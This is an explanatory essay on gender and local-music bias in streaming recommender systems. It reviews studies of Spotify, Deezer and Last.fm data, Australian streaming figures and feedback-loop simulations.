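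These results are easier to compare with those in *Break the Loop* if both are expressed as bias disparities. A bias disparity is the relative change from women's share of chosen or past listening to their share of recommendations.

| Recommendations | Women's share | Baseline | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Break the Loop*, personalised, artists | 25.4% | 25.3% | +0.01 |
| *Break the Loop*, personalised, songs | 29.0% | 25.3% | +0.14 |
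| *Break the Loop*, most popular artists | 32.4% | 25.3% | +0.28 |
| Spotify, all programmed streams, 2020 | 23.6% | 21.8% | +0.08 |
| Spotify, editorial playlists, about 2023 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 0.00 |
| Spotify, Discover Weekly, about 2023 | 19.7% | 23.1% | −0.15 |

The Spotify rows include mixed groups, while the others cover only solo artists. Even so, Discover Weekly stands out, and it is the row closest to what people usually mean when they say "the algorithm" leaves women out.

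The gender of Discover Weekly's listeners probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. Songs by women and mixed groups made up 19.2% of men's plays and 31.9% of women's, so a feature used mostly by men would have a low figure. But for Discover Weekly to reach 19.7% just by matching what each gender usually plays, only about 4% of its plays could have come from women, compared with about 31% of all plays, as implied by the overall share of 23.1%. The people who use the playlist may still differ in other ways, such as a stronger taste for metal or rap.

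*Music Demographics, Accountability and Short Blasts of Finnish Metal* (2018), a blog post on the same website, offers a more convincing explanation. Discover Weekly learned from which songs appeared together in users' playlists, and men made more and longer playlists than women did. Men's tastes therefore had more weight in everyone's recommendations, including women's. The post also noted that women's share was significantly higher in editorial playlists than in direct listening at the time, because Spotify's editors had deliberately worked to raise it. If editors also raised women's share in 2020, the small advantage that Epps-Darling and colleagues found in programmed streams could easily hide a disadvantage in the algorithmic ones.

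Newer figures are less detailed, and none isolates what the algorithms recommended. Women had 26% of listening on Deezer in September 2025 and performed 30 of the 100 most-streamed tracks (Deezer (2025)). By February 2026 their share of listening was 27% (Deezer (2026)). That Eric Alper's *Spotify Champions Equity in Music as Women Artists Gain More Ground*, a blog post that relays company figures, reports that women were 44% of the 100 most-streamed artists on Spotify's global editorial playlists in 2024. That is well above women's share of the Hot 100, but it counts artists rather than streams and covers only the top 100.

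### Do recommendations change what people choose?

Epps-Darling and colleagues also looked at 200,000 paying American users over 28 days in September 2018. People who heard more women on algorithmic playlists also played more women when they chose the music themselves. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and favourite genre. It was stronger for men than for women, and for people under 30 than for those over 45. Their model accounted for about 36% of the variation among users it hadn't been trained on.

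This result doesn't show that recommendations change people's taste, although some later papers treat it that way. The personalised playlists were built from people's listening, so someone who plays Beyoncé every day will get more women from the algorithm and keep playing Beyoncé even if the recommendations have no influence. The paper's abstract refers to "future organic listening", but both shares come from the same four weeks, so the data can't show which came first. The paper itself says that its results aren't causal. An experiment could settle the question by recommending more music by women to randomly chosen users than their listening histories would produce, then tracking what they search for.

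The paper also reports no significant difference between men and women in this sample in how much they listen to female artists. This is hard to accept, because the Spotify-wide snapshot has a gap of nearly 13 percentage points, and Shakespeare and colleagues also found that listeners lean towards artists of their own gender. The test statistic was only 0.04, which is remarkably low for 200,000 people. The researchers may have run the test on the percentages instead of the number of streams or listeners, which would make almost any difference look insignificant.

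### Songs with the same rank

None of these comparisons shows whether a service treats equally promising songs equally. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) tested this for one set of playlists in *Playlisting Favorites*. Each week in 2017, Spotify's editors in every country put 50 new songs on a list called New Music Friday. They ranked the songs by hand, and each song kept its rank for the seven days it was on the list.

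The logic of the test comes from research on hiring. If an employer scores every applicant, and the women it hires do better at work than the men it hires with the same scores, the employer must have scored the women too low. Similarly, if songs by women at rank 12 go on to get more streams than songs by men at the same rank, the editors have underrated the women, and if the women's songs get fewer streams, the editors have overrated them. The researchers don't need to know what makes a song good, because the rank already reflects the editors' judgement.

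This works only if editors try to put the most promising songs first, and they seem to have done so. More than 80% of the songs at rank 1 reached a country's daily top 200, compared with about half at rank 5 and a quarter at rank 10. A high rank itself also brings a song more listeners, but in earlier work two of the researchers attributed only about half of the relationship between rank and success to this effect.

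The data covered 14,747 entries in the top 20 places of the lists, from 26 countries between April and December. Women, or women together with mixed groups, had 21% of them. A simplified version of the main calculation is

log of streams = a + b × rank + c × woman

where "woman" is 1 for a song by a woman and 0 otherwise, and a varies by country. The estimate for b was −0.488, so each step down the list went with a fall of 0.488 in the log of streams. The estimate for c was −0.682. At the same rank, then, women's songs did worse by as much as if they had been 0.682/0.488, or 1.4, places further down. The editors had placed them 1.4 ranks higher than their later streams justified. Songs on independent labels had a larger advantage, of about two ranks.

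Aguiar and colleagues also estimated that the editors behaved as if a stream of a woman's song were worth roughly 10% more than a stream of a man's. The estimates ranged from 8% to 17%, depending on the measure of success.

Less promotion by Spotify after that first week doesn't seem to explain why the women's songs did worse. The results were nearly the same when the researchers counted only streams from the week the songs were on the list. The difference also remained after they accounted for the other Spotify playlists that had added each song. They couldn't fully account for promotion elsewhere, such as radio. If radio stations played the men's songs more, those songs would get more streams on Spotify too, and the editors would appear more favorable to women than they were.

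The size of the advantage also depends on songs low on the list. Men's and women's songs did about equally well in the top ten, and the gap appeared only from rank 11 to rank 20. Spotify published streams only for each country's daily top 200, and most songs at those ranks never reached it, so the researchers counted them as having no streams. The estimate therefore relies heavily on the minority that charted.

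Listeners' prejudice is a more basic problem for the test. Suppose a man and a woman release equally good songs, but a tenth of listeners skip anything sung by a woman. If an editor judges only the music and ranks the songs equally, the woman's song will get fewer streams, and the test will show that the editor favoured her. An editor who ranks her lower because of those listeners will appear unbiased. Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge that their test takes listeners' tastes as given. It measures whether editors depart from those tastes, which is a sensible question for an economist but leaves out much of what women in music complain about.

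The test measures how editors ranked the songs on the list, not how they chose them. Editors could have ranked the women on the list generously and still kept too many other women off it. Because people ranked these songs, the result is weak evidence about Discover Weekly or any other algorithm. It fits the 2018 blog post, which described a deliberate effort by Spotify's editors to include women. Around the same time, the journalist Liz Pelly found several of Spotify's biggest playlists "staggeringly male-dominated". Her finding is compatible with the test result because she counted songs, and editors can give women a small advantage on lists that still consist mostly of men.

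### A playlist called "Country Music"

In September 2019, the American country singer Martina McBride started a Spotify playlist called "Country Music". The app suggested about ten songs at a time, with a button for more. McBride had to press the button 13 times, and had been shown 135 songs by men, before the app suggested a song by a woman. She posted about it on Instagram, and a Spotify representative who spoke to her had not known about the problem.

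Jada Watson, who runs a research project on country music called SongData, repeated the trial on September 24. Watson (2019) reports in *Reflecting on Spotify's Recommender System* that the first 121 suggestions were all by men. Miranda Lambert's "Mama's Broken Heart" was number 122. Only six of the first 200 songs were by women, and another five were by groups or duos of men and women. Watson kept going until the suggestions started over, after 430 songs.

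| Performers | Songs | Share of songs | Number of acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 372 | 87% | 148 |
| Women | 40 | 9% | 20 |
| Men and women together | 18 | 4% | 8 |

Women came later in the list than their low share of the songs can explain. If Spotify had shuffled these 430 songs, the chance of getting no women in the first 121 would have been less than one in a million. If the shuffle had kept each woman's songs together, the chance would still have been only about one in a thousand. Something in the ranking put women at the back. Differences between listeners can't be the reason, because this is a single list, unlike the averages in *Break the Loop*.

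Nobody outside Spotify could tell why the software recommended so many men. The playlist had no songs yet, so the software probably relied mainly on the title. It may have looked for songs that users had often put in other playlists with similar names, and those songs may have been mostly by men. It may also have favoured the most popular country songs. Either explanation would produce this result even if the software had no information about the singers' gender.

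One account is enough to prove that the suggestions occurred, and a second account got almost the same ones two weeks later, so a fluke or one person's odd listening history is an unlikely explanation. Two accounts can't show how many users saw something similar. The trial also doesn't show what happens when a playlist is called "Country Favourites" or already has three songs by Dolly Parton. It tested one feature that had almost no information to use, and most recommendations are based on much more.

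Researchers can learn more by creating many accounts and changing one thing at a time. *Tracking Gendered Streams* describes experiments of this kind on Spotify, with automated listeners registered as men or women. The experiments gave no strong sign that the service treated the two groups differently, but men were heavily over-represented in its recommendations to both. Harvard's *Spotify*, a student essay on what appears to be the same research, reports that 80% of the recommended artists were male and 15% female. The essay notes that this broadly follows the imbalance in the industry. Whether these figures show over-representation of men therefore depends again on the baseline, since 15% is far below half but not far below women's share of solo acts.

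That choice of baseline is especially awkward for country music, because its radio stations play so few women. Songs by women received 9.87% of airplay on American country radio in 2023, then a record low, and 8.08% in 2025 (SongData's *Two Years Later*). A typical station now plays about 29 songs by women and 294 by men each day. Because the 2023 share was a record low, the share in 2019 must have been higher than 9.87%. Spotify's 9% in Watson's trial was therefore slightly lower than the share on country radio, which was already notorious for leaving women out.

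Streaming audiences have since shown they will play women who sing country. The most-streamed song in the United States in the first half of 2026 was Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", with nearly 571 million plays (ArtistDirect's *Women Dominate Luminates 2026 Midyear Streaming and Radio Charts* (2026)). Langley was also one of only three women to reach number one on country radio in 2025. Those three received almost 45% of the airplay that country stations gave to songs by women that year.

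## Do recommendations push out local music?

Some recommender systems give people less music from their own country than they already play, while others give them more. In *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns*, Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) found both effects using the 2018 and 2019 listening records of about 13,000 Last.fm members, focusing on 20 countries. American artists had about 40% of the plays in an average country, and about half in Australia and Canada.

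The researchers trained two recommenders on these records and had each pick ten songs per listener. One, ItemKNN, treats two songs as similar if the same people tend to play both, and recommends songs similar to those a listener already plays. The other, NeuMF, gives every listener and song a vector, as matrix factorisation does, but feeds the vectors into a neural network that predicts which songs the listener will play.

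In every country outside the United States, NeuMF recommended more American music than people played, and less local music. In Germany, American artists had a little under 40% of plays but about 50% of recommendations. On average, ItemKNN recommended American music about as often as people played it. In Japan, Turkey, Italy and Finland, it recommended considerably more local music than people played.

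The data included very few listeners from some of these countries: 115 each from Japan and Turkey, and 208 from Australia. Lesota and colleagues also caution that Last.fm may attract people who are unusually interested in foreign music, especially in countries where few people use it.

### A second test with Deezer users

Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, repeated the experiment on the Last.fm records and then on a month of streams from Deezer. The Deezer data covered March 2019 and 30,000 randomly chosen users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil. They measured bias as

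bias = average over all listeners of (local share of recommendations − local share of listening)

A positive number means the software recommends more local music than people play, and a negative number means it recommends less. Suppose 40% of Ana's plays are local but only 30% of her recommendations are. Her difference is −0.10. If 10% of Ben's plays are local and 20% of his recommendations are, his difference is +0.10, and the bias for the pair is zero. So the bias can be near zero even when individual listeners are recommended more or less local music than they usually play. The measure counts percentage points, unlike the bias disparity used in studies of gender, so a drop from 40% to 30% counts the same as a drop from 10% to zero.

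Matrosova and colleagues got much the same results as the 2022 study when they used the original settings and the Last.fm records. NeuMF was biased against local music in all three countries. ItemKNN was biased towards it in Germany and Brazil and slightly against it in France. They then changed one part of the test at a time.

| Change | Example of the effect |
|---|---|
| Deezer records instead of Last.fm | In lists of ten, both models favoured local music in all three countries |
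| Training on one country's listeners only | On Last.fm, NeuMF now favoured local music in Germany, and ItemKNN was against it in Brazil |
| Longer lists | One version of NeuMF was against local music in lists of up to 45 songs and in favour from 50 songs on |
| Training the same model again | For France, NeuMF came out against local music in some runs and in favour in others |
| Different country labels | On Deezer, NeuMF in Germany went from against local music to in favour |

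The two sets of records cover very different listeners. Only one of the ten songs that French Last.fm members played most was by a French act, Wax Tailor, and it was in English. Six were by British acts such as Portishead and Radiohead, and most were at least a decade old. On Deezer, French acts had seven of the top ten songs, mostly recent rap and dance tracks. In Brazil, local music's share of streams was 2.5 times higher on Deezer than on Last.fm.

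The mix of countries may matter too. French listeners made up about 2% of the 2022 study's sample but a third of the Deezer sample, so a model trained on all the Deezer users had much more evidence about French taste. A real service has users in far more than three countries and can train a separate model for each, a set-up the researchers consider realistic. Their results for Brazil suggest that separate models won't always help local music.

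The effect of list length is harder to explain. The shorter lists probably better reflect what listeners hear, since most people never get to the fiftieth song. Results differ between runs because NeuMF starts from random numbers and learns from a random part of the data. Matrosova and colleagues therefore trained each version 20 times. A single run could have given either result for France.

The 2022 finding may still hold for the listeners it covered, but it doesn't show that neural recommenders in general push out local music. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (2024), which simulated 100 rounds of recommendation, also found that the effect depended on the model. Neither experiment tested the software that Deezer or Spotify used.

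### Which country is an artist from?

All these results depend on each artist's country label. Deezer has one label for where an artist comes from and another for where the artist is mainly active. A rapper who grew up in Belgium and built a career in Paris may be Belgian by the first and French by the second. Matrosova and colleagues compared both with the MusicBrainz labels that the 2022 study used.

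| Listeners | Source of labels | Streams with a label | Local share of labelled streams | Local share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Deezer, activity | 76% | 50% | 38% |
| France | Deezer, origin | 75% | 34% | 26% |
| France | MusicBrainz | 76% | 38% | 29% |
| Germany | Deezer, activity | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Germany | Deezer, origin | 62% | 30% | 18% |
| Germany | MusicBrainz | 69% | 33% | 23% |
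| Brazil | Deezer, activity | 41% | 48% | 19% |
| Brazil | Deezer, origin | 36% | 37% | 13% |
| Brazil | MusicBrainz | 38% | 38% | 14% |

Half of the labelled French streams counted as local by the artist's country of activity, but only 34% did by country of origin. Country of activity may be more useful to readers who care about jobs in the French music business, and country of origin to those who care about where artists grew up.

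In Germany, NeuMF recommended less local music than people played when artists were labelled by country of activity, but more when they were labelled by country of origin. The difference must come from artists who count as local under only one of the labels. NeuMF may have under-recommended artists who had moved to Germany, or over-recommended Germans who had left.

Missing labels are a bigger problem in Brazil. The last column of the table treats every unlabelled stream as foreign, which makes Brazilians look much less interested in local music than the French. If every unlabelled stream were local, Brazil's local share by country of activity would be 78% instead of 19%, and France's would be 62% instead of 38%. The 2022 study dropped unlabelled music, but doing the same on Deezer would discard most Brazilian streams.

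Country labels can also be wrong. Last.fm's list of top songs, for example, labels the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch. Matrosova and colleagues recommend fixing the labels before testing more recommenders and, until then, checking each result against several sources of labels. A few of their results are consistent across all three sources they used. Brazil nearly always had the largest bias in favour of local music, perhaps because many Brazilian Deezer users play almost nothing else.

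An artist's country does not always match the language of their songs. The French DJs David Guetta and DJ Snake were in the French top ten with songs in English, while Angèle, who sings in French, is Belgian. This distinction is central to a dispute in Australia.

### Australia's shrinking share

Australian songwriters' share of audio streams in Australia fell from 13.6% in the year to June 2021 to 9.5% in the year to June 2025. A year later it was 8.5%, according to APRA AMCOS's *25-26 Year in Review* (2026). APRA AMCOS collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, and it wants the government to set minimum levels of local music for streaming services. One of its executives has warned that the share could be 5% by 2031, according to The Point's *Spotify Wrapped is a stitch-up for Australian artists* (2026). If the share falls by the same proportion over the next five years as it did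 over the last five, it will reach 5.3%.

These figures are based on the songwriters' nationality, not the performers'. Sarah Aarons and Kevin Parker, both Australian, worked on a song for the BTS album *Arirang*, so streams of it may count partly as Australian even though BTS is a Korean group. A song performed by an Australian but written by an American may not count as Australian at all.

The best data on performers come from *Reversing the decline of Australian music* (Page and Harrington, 2025), a paper for the Australia Institute, a think tank. Will Page used to be Spotify's chief economist. The paper covers the 10,000 most-streamed artists in Australia in each year from 2021 to 2024, who account for almost 90% of streams. Australian acts' share of those streams fell from 12% to 8%. The number of Australian acts in the top 10,000 also fell by about a fifth, from 932 to 773 in the paper's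 summary or from 962 to 766 in its appendix.

Australian artists' streams rose slightly between 2021 and 2024, from 7.9 billion to 8.1 billion, but their share fell because total streaming in the country grew by half. Since then, their streams seem to have fallen too. Total streams grew by only 0.6% in the year to June 2026, so APRA AMCOS's percentages imply that Australian songwriters lost about a tenth of their streams that year.

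The appendix also makes it possible to see which artists lost ground.

| Rank among artists streamed in Australia | Australian share of streams, 2021 | Australian share of streams, 2024 | Change in number of Australian streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 13.0% | 8.3% | −4% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 10.9% | 8.7% | +14% |
| All 10,000 | 12.2% | 8.4% | +2% |

Nearly four fifths of the fall in share came from the top 1,000 artists. This is a little surprising if recommendations caused the fall, because unknown artists depend on them more than stars do. But an artist who doesn't get recommended early on may never become a star, so weak recommendations a few years ago could mean fewer hits today. Australia has few recent stars. Its most-streamed act in 2024, at number 41, was The Wiggles, a children's group that has been going for decades. Of the six Australian acts in the top 100, only The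 Kid Laroi had started out in the past ten years.

### Do algorithms ignore geography?

Page and Harrington think recommendation algorithms respond to a song's language but not to the artist's nationality. Someone in Copenhagen who plays songs in Danish gets more songs in Danish, nearly all by Danes, while someone in Melbourne who plays songs in English gets more songs in English, most of them American. Page and Harrington also think early collaborative filtering kept some local taste because friends in one place tend to hear the same music, but newer systems depend more on general popularity and on how songs sound.

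Local music is doing well in Denmark, where sixteen of the top twenty albums and fifteen of the top twenty songs in 2024 were by Danish artists performing in Danish. Local music has also become more prominent in Italy, Germany and France, and Brazil's YouTube charts had no foreign artists. *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (2021) had already found that the music people play on Spotify was becoming more varied from country to country.

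Britain and Canada seem to share Australia's problem. In 2024, Canada had eight of its own artists in its top 100 and Australia had six, but in the top 1,000 Australia had 104 and Canada had 78. Canada's lead in the top 100 comes largely from a few superstars such as Drake and The Weeknd. The Music's *Local Aus Content Woes Revealed In New Report* also reports that local listening in Canada has the same problems overall.

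This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations, because Danes may like songs in Danish enough to fill their charts with them even if no service recommended anything. Charts also shifted between American and local music before streaming services existed. Chart research that Lesota and colleagues review found that American music gained ground in the Netherlands, Germany and France until the late 1980s, and that more local music appeared in the 1990s.

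The software also has some information about geography. Spotify lists a listener's rough location among the inputs to its recommendations, but doesn't disclose how much difference it makes. New Zealand is another case that doesn't fit neatly. Its songwriters' share of local streams is even lower than Australia's and fell from 5.6% to 4.0% over five years, but it rose slightly in the latest year, from 3.8% to 4.0%.

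The Point, which the Australia Institute runs, blames large language models for making playlists from the data of people with similar tastes. That method is collaborative filtering, which doesn't need to identify a song's language. Language models are also too new to explain most of a fall that began by 2021, though they may matter more in future. In a passage The Music quotes from the report, Page argues that these models treat all music in English as one body of material and tend to favour established artists.

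A more likely cause is the size of the American audience. Suppose an artist has nine million American fans and one million Australian fans. A fifth of the Americans also play a band from Ohio, and a fifth of the Australians also play a band from Perth. If the software looked only at Australian fans, it would recommend the Perth band to them. But if it pools all ten million fans, 18% play the Ohio band and only 2% play the Perth band, so it recommends the Ohio band to everyone, including Australians. A real system also uses the rest of each person's listening history, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

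This would produce the pattern Page and Harrington describe even if the software could not recognise language. Nearly all the fans of a rapper who performs in Danish live in Denmark, so pooling them with everyone else hardly changes what the system recommends to them. Pooling could change recommendations more for fans of an Australian rock band, because it shares them with hundreds of American bands.

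Comparing Danish artists who sing in English with those who sing in Danish would test this idea. If a shared audience is the problem, those who sing in English should have lost ground in Denmark, much as Australian artists have at home, while those who sing in Danish gained. If both groups did equally well, something else would have to explain Denmark's success, such as stronger local labels or national pride.

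### What the playlists contain

In February 2025, researchers at two Melbourne universities compared 5,000 Spotify playlists, some made by human editors and some by AI. Malik and Morrow describe the comparison in *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (2026). The data covered 2.27 million tracks and 12,333 artists from seven English-speaking countries: the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Ireland and Jamaica. The Victorian Music Development Office, a state music agency, paid for the research.

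The AI playlists in every country were very similar to the American ones. They used a quarter as many different tracks as the editors' playlists and were less likely to include regional music. Limelight's *New research examines Australian music in Spotify algorithms* adds that Spotify has 115 million active users in North America and 12.5 million in Australia.

Popularity bias may account for much of the American advantage. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones. Software that recommends established artists more often will therefore recommend fewer Australians, even without information about where artists live.

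Malik and Morrow concluded that AI makes it harder for less established artists to break through, but they found no evidence that it was "killing" Australian music. A comparison from one month can't show what caused a fall over several years, because AI playlists might have been just as American in 2021. All seven countries speak English, so the study also can't test whether a different language would have protected local music. Repeating the study every year and including Denmark would help.

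The fall also extends beyond Spotify. On platforms for user-uploaded content, plays of Australian songwriters' work fell from 29.0 billion to 26.9 billion in the year to June 2026, while total plays grew by more than a quarter, so the Australian share dropped from about 5.0% to 3.6%. A fault in one company's music algorithm couldn't explain this, though these platforms rely on recommendations too. APRA AMCOS also points to the growing amount of material from around the world, which would reduce the Australian share even if recommendations were fair.

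### Old songs

Another possible cause is that new Australian music now competes with every old hit. Rock became the country's largest streaming genre in 2025, with 26.1 billion streams, about a quarter of the total. AC/DC was the only Australian act among its ten most-streamed artists, which included Fleetwood Mac, Radiohead, Metallica and Queen, according to RMIT's *Rock is now Australia's most popular streaming genre*. Charlotte Markowitsch, who researches rock audiences at RMIT, finds that when people name the "best" rock music, they tend to return to a familiar set of British and American men.

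A shift toward old music lowers the local share only if old music is less Australian than new music. For example, if Australian artists get 12% of the streams of new songs and 6% of the streams of old ones, then raising old songs from half of all listening to 70% lowers the local share from 9% to 7.8%. Even that large shift lowers the share by just over one percentage point, while the real fall since 2021 is about five points. Old songs could explain more of the fall if hardly any of them were Australian.

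The streaming services could check this easily by separating the figures by release year. If the Australian share has fallen just as much among songs released in the past 18 months, old music isn't the main cause.

### Radio and record labels

Radio used to introduce many Australians to local music, and stations have Australian content quotas. But 72% of adults now use a music streaming service in a given week, up from 37% in 2017, according to *Trends and developments in viewing and listening 2024-25* (2026) by ACMA, the country's media regulator. About 64% listen to the radio. Community stations play twice as much local music as commercial networks, according to Monash University's *Community radio delivers $153m in value to Australian music* (2026). The same research found that community radio had introduced 1.6 million people to a local or emerging artist, and that 1.5 million of these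 listeners went on to look for the artist on a streaming service.

So a decline in radio could reduce local streaming even if the algorithms stayed the same. The timing fits the longer trend but not the latest year. ACMA's *How we watch and listen to content* (2026) found that radio listening and streaming were steady in 2025, when Australian songwriters began their largest annual loss of share in four years. The effect could be delayed, since an artist whom radio ignored in 2022 might otherwise have had a hit in 2026.

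The effect of record labels is harder to measure. Fewer local hits give labels less reason to invest in local artists, which may lead to fewer hits later. Successful artists also leave. The Kid Laroi, for example, now has American labels and managers. Researchers could compare Australian and American songs that had similar marketing budgets and radio play in Australia. If the Australian songs still got fewer recommendations, a lack of promotion couldn't fully explain the gap.

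### What listeners want

Australians may also prefer foreign music, though surveys suggest a mixed picture. The *Listening In research series*, from the government agency Music Australia, found strong goodwill towards local artists among keen music listeners. In that group, 66% wanted to hear more Australian music but only 33% actively looked for it, and 51% didn't consider where an artist came from when choosing what to play (Music Australia, 2025). Some of them found searching for new music a chore.

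A July 2025 survey by Spotify and the polling firm YouGov had more positive results. It covered 4,017 adults who stream music. Spotify's *New Study Reveals Australians Love Discovering New Music*, published the day before Page's paper, reports that 81% found it easy to find Australian artists and 61% were satisfied with the amount of Australian music available.

The two surveys don't really conflict. A person can find Australian music easily by searching for it, want more of it, and still leave on a playlist with hardly any. Most people in Music Australia's research also thought Australian music was easy to get. Spotify's results are good evidence that local artists are available on the service, but they give little idea of how often it recommends them. People may also tell a pollster they want more local music because saying so sounds patriotic.

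A drop in quality seems unlikely to be the cause. APRA AMCOS's income from abroad rose from 47.3 million Australian dollars in 2018–19 to 107.3 million in 2025–26. Some of that money comes from tours by old stars and from the music in the cartoon *Bluey*, so the increase doesn't prove that new bands are thriving, but it shows that foreign audiences are still interested in Australian songwriters.

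Streaming services already have data that could settle much of this question. None of the Australian figures separate programmed streams from organic ones, which listeners seek out themselves. If Australian music has kept its share of organic streams but lost share in programmed ones, recommendations are the likely cause. If it has lost share equally in both, taste, old songs or weaker promotion become more likely explanations, although past recommendations also influence what people search for.

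An experiment would be more convincing, as it would for music by women. A service could replace some foreign songs with local ones that the software rated about equally, for randomly chosen Australian users. If those users skipped the local songs no more often than the foreign ones, and later searched for more Australian artists themselves, the usual recommendations must have been holding local music back. If they skipped the local songs much more often, the usual recommendations would have matched their taste.

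## Why can exclusion reinforce itself?

Recommender systems learn from what people play, and their recommendations influence what people play next. Researchers call this a feedback loop. An artist who starts with few plays may stay obscure because the system has little data about her, so it recommends her to few people and collects little more data.

In an invented case, a new singer's song has 20 plays. With so little evidence, the software gives it a low and unreliable score and puts it far down most lists, where few people see it. A week later it has 23 plays. Another song stayed near the top that week and went from 2,000 plays to 2,600, so it now has 113 times as many plays as the singer's song, up from 100 times. The service then retrains its model on the new records, which add much more evidence about the other song than about hers.

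Google engineers describe the same cycle at YouTube Music. According to Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, the model that ranks the app's home page trains continuously on the past four weeks of what people saw and played there. Songs that it ranked highly get seen and played, and those plays count in their favour in the next round of training. The system also becomes worse at judging songs it hasn't shown. (The paper is unrelated to *Break the Loop*, the 2021 audit of artists' gender.)

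Researchers can fairly easily measure whether rarely played songs are also rarely recommended. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested a model from Deezer on a public collection of Spotify playlists. Songs that were common in the model's training data made up an even larger share of its recommendations, and many rare songs got none. The Gini index of the recommendations was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum inequality.

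The loop needs a bias of this kind to make exclusion worse. If recommendations gave every group exactly its current share, and people accepted them equally often for each group, the shares would stay the same in the next round of data.

### When a small bias grows

In this example with invented numbers, a group of artists gets 25% of all listening. Recommendations account for half of all listening, and the recommender gives the group 90% of its current share. The group's future share depends on the other half, which people choose for themselves.

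If people's own choices stay at 25%, then

next share = 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 0.9 × current share

The group's share falls to 23.75% in the first round and settles near 22.7%. But if people's own choices follow what they heard in the previous round, both halves shrink:

next share = 0.5 × current share + 0.5 × 0.9 × current share = 0.95 × current share

The group now loses 5% of its remaining share in every round. The table also includes a case in between, where people's own choices move halfway from 25% towards the group's current share.

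| Round | Own choices fixed | Own choices move halfway | Own choices follow fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 21.5% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 22.7% | 20.8% | 9.0% |

All three groups lose the same amount in the first round, so a one-round test would show no difference between them. The loss keeps compounding only in the last column. In the other two, people keep some attachment to their original tastes, which eventually stops the loss from growing.

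The most important unknown is therefore how much recommendations change what people later choose for themselves. Spotify's records show that people who hear more music by women in their recommendations also choose more of it themselves, but the records don't show which comes first.

### The Music Lab experiment

Popularity can also build on itself without a recommender system. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

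Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the experiment ran the same music market eight times.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose without seeing the counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. Songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

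In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. This version is much like a ranked list of recommendations. It can't show whether people chose the top songs because they were popular or because they were at the top, but either habit would keep the loop going.

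*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up, gave participants distorted information about songs' popularity. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

These experiments show that small early differences between songs can grow large. They don't show that a group of artists will fall behind, because the researchers didn't compare groups. If songs by men and women started equal, good and bad luck should roughly even out across many songs. A group loses out when its members more often start with fewer plays or lower rankings, which a biased recommender or an unequal history can cause.

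### Artificial listeners

Nobody can restart a streaming service and run it again with a different algorithm, so most research on the loop uses simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created 100 artificial users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each user chose the item with the highest value of

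known appeal × rank^(−0.8)

Under this rule, a user chooses the item in tenth place over the one in first only if it appeals to them more than six times as much. The researchers say their results also held for other rules.

One study compared recommenders trained only once with recommenders retrained at every step. After a single training, users with similar tastes became slightly more alike in what they consumed, but the effect soon faded. With repeated retraining, they kept growing more alike, beyond what an ideal recommender with perfect knowledge of their tastes would have produced, and the recommendations served them no better. Of the methods tested, only random recommendation avoided this. Users who got less out of the system had generally grown more like the user whose tastes were most similar to theirs.

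The users' tastes never changed, so people can play a narrower range of things without their tastes narrowing. A service that treats plays purely as a measure of users' tastes will then infer their preferences incorrectly.

Mansoury and colleagues studied how this can affect a minority of users. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), they took about a million film ratings from 6,040 people and ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, artificial users picked films from their recommendations and rated them, and the recommenders retrained on the enlarged data. The average popularity of the films in the data changes in each round according to

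new average = P + Kθ / (N + K)

P is the old average, N is the number of existing ratings, K is the number of new ones, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than the average. If 1,000 existing ratings are for films averaging 50 viewers, and 100 new ratings are for films averaging 60, the new average is 50.9. The average keeps rising as long as θ stays above zero. The paper's derivation assumes this, so the formula can't be used to predict where the rise will stop. In the simulation, the recommended films became more popular over the 20 rounds under all three methods, and fewer different films appeared across all users' lists.

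Women were 28% of the users and gave about a quarter of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in their records moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's taste. Men's records moved slightly away from that average. Women's records changed significantly more from their original mix than men's did under every method.

This result concerns women as viewers, not as film-makers, but it also matters for creators whose audience is a minority on a service, because the records that would have led the software to recommend their work become less distinctive. The size of the effect depends on the strong assumption that every film added to a user's record came from a recommendation, when real viewers also find films for themselves.

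### One hundred rounds of local music

In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer simulation of music recommendations. They used Last.fm records from 2018 and 2019, with 11,776 listeners and about 100,000 songs. On average, 18% of the songs in a listener's history were local. In each of 100 rounds, a model recommended ten new songs to each listener, the simulation added one of them to the listener's history, and the model was retrained. The top song had a 15% chance of being added and the tenth had a 6% chance, so position mattered far less than in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

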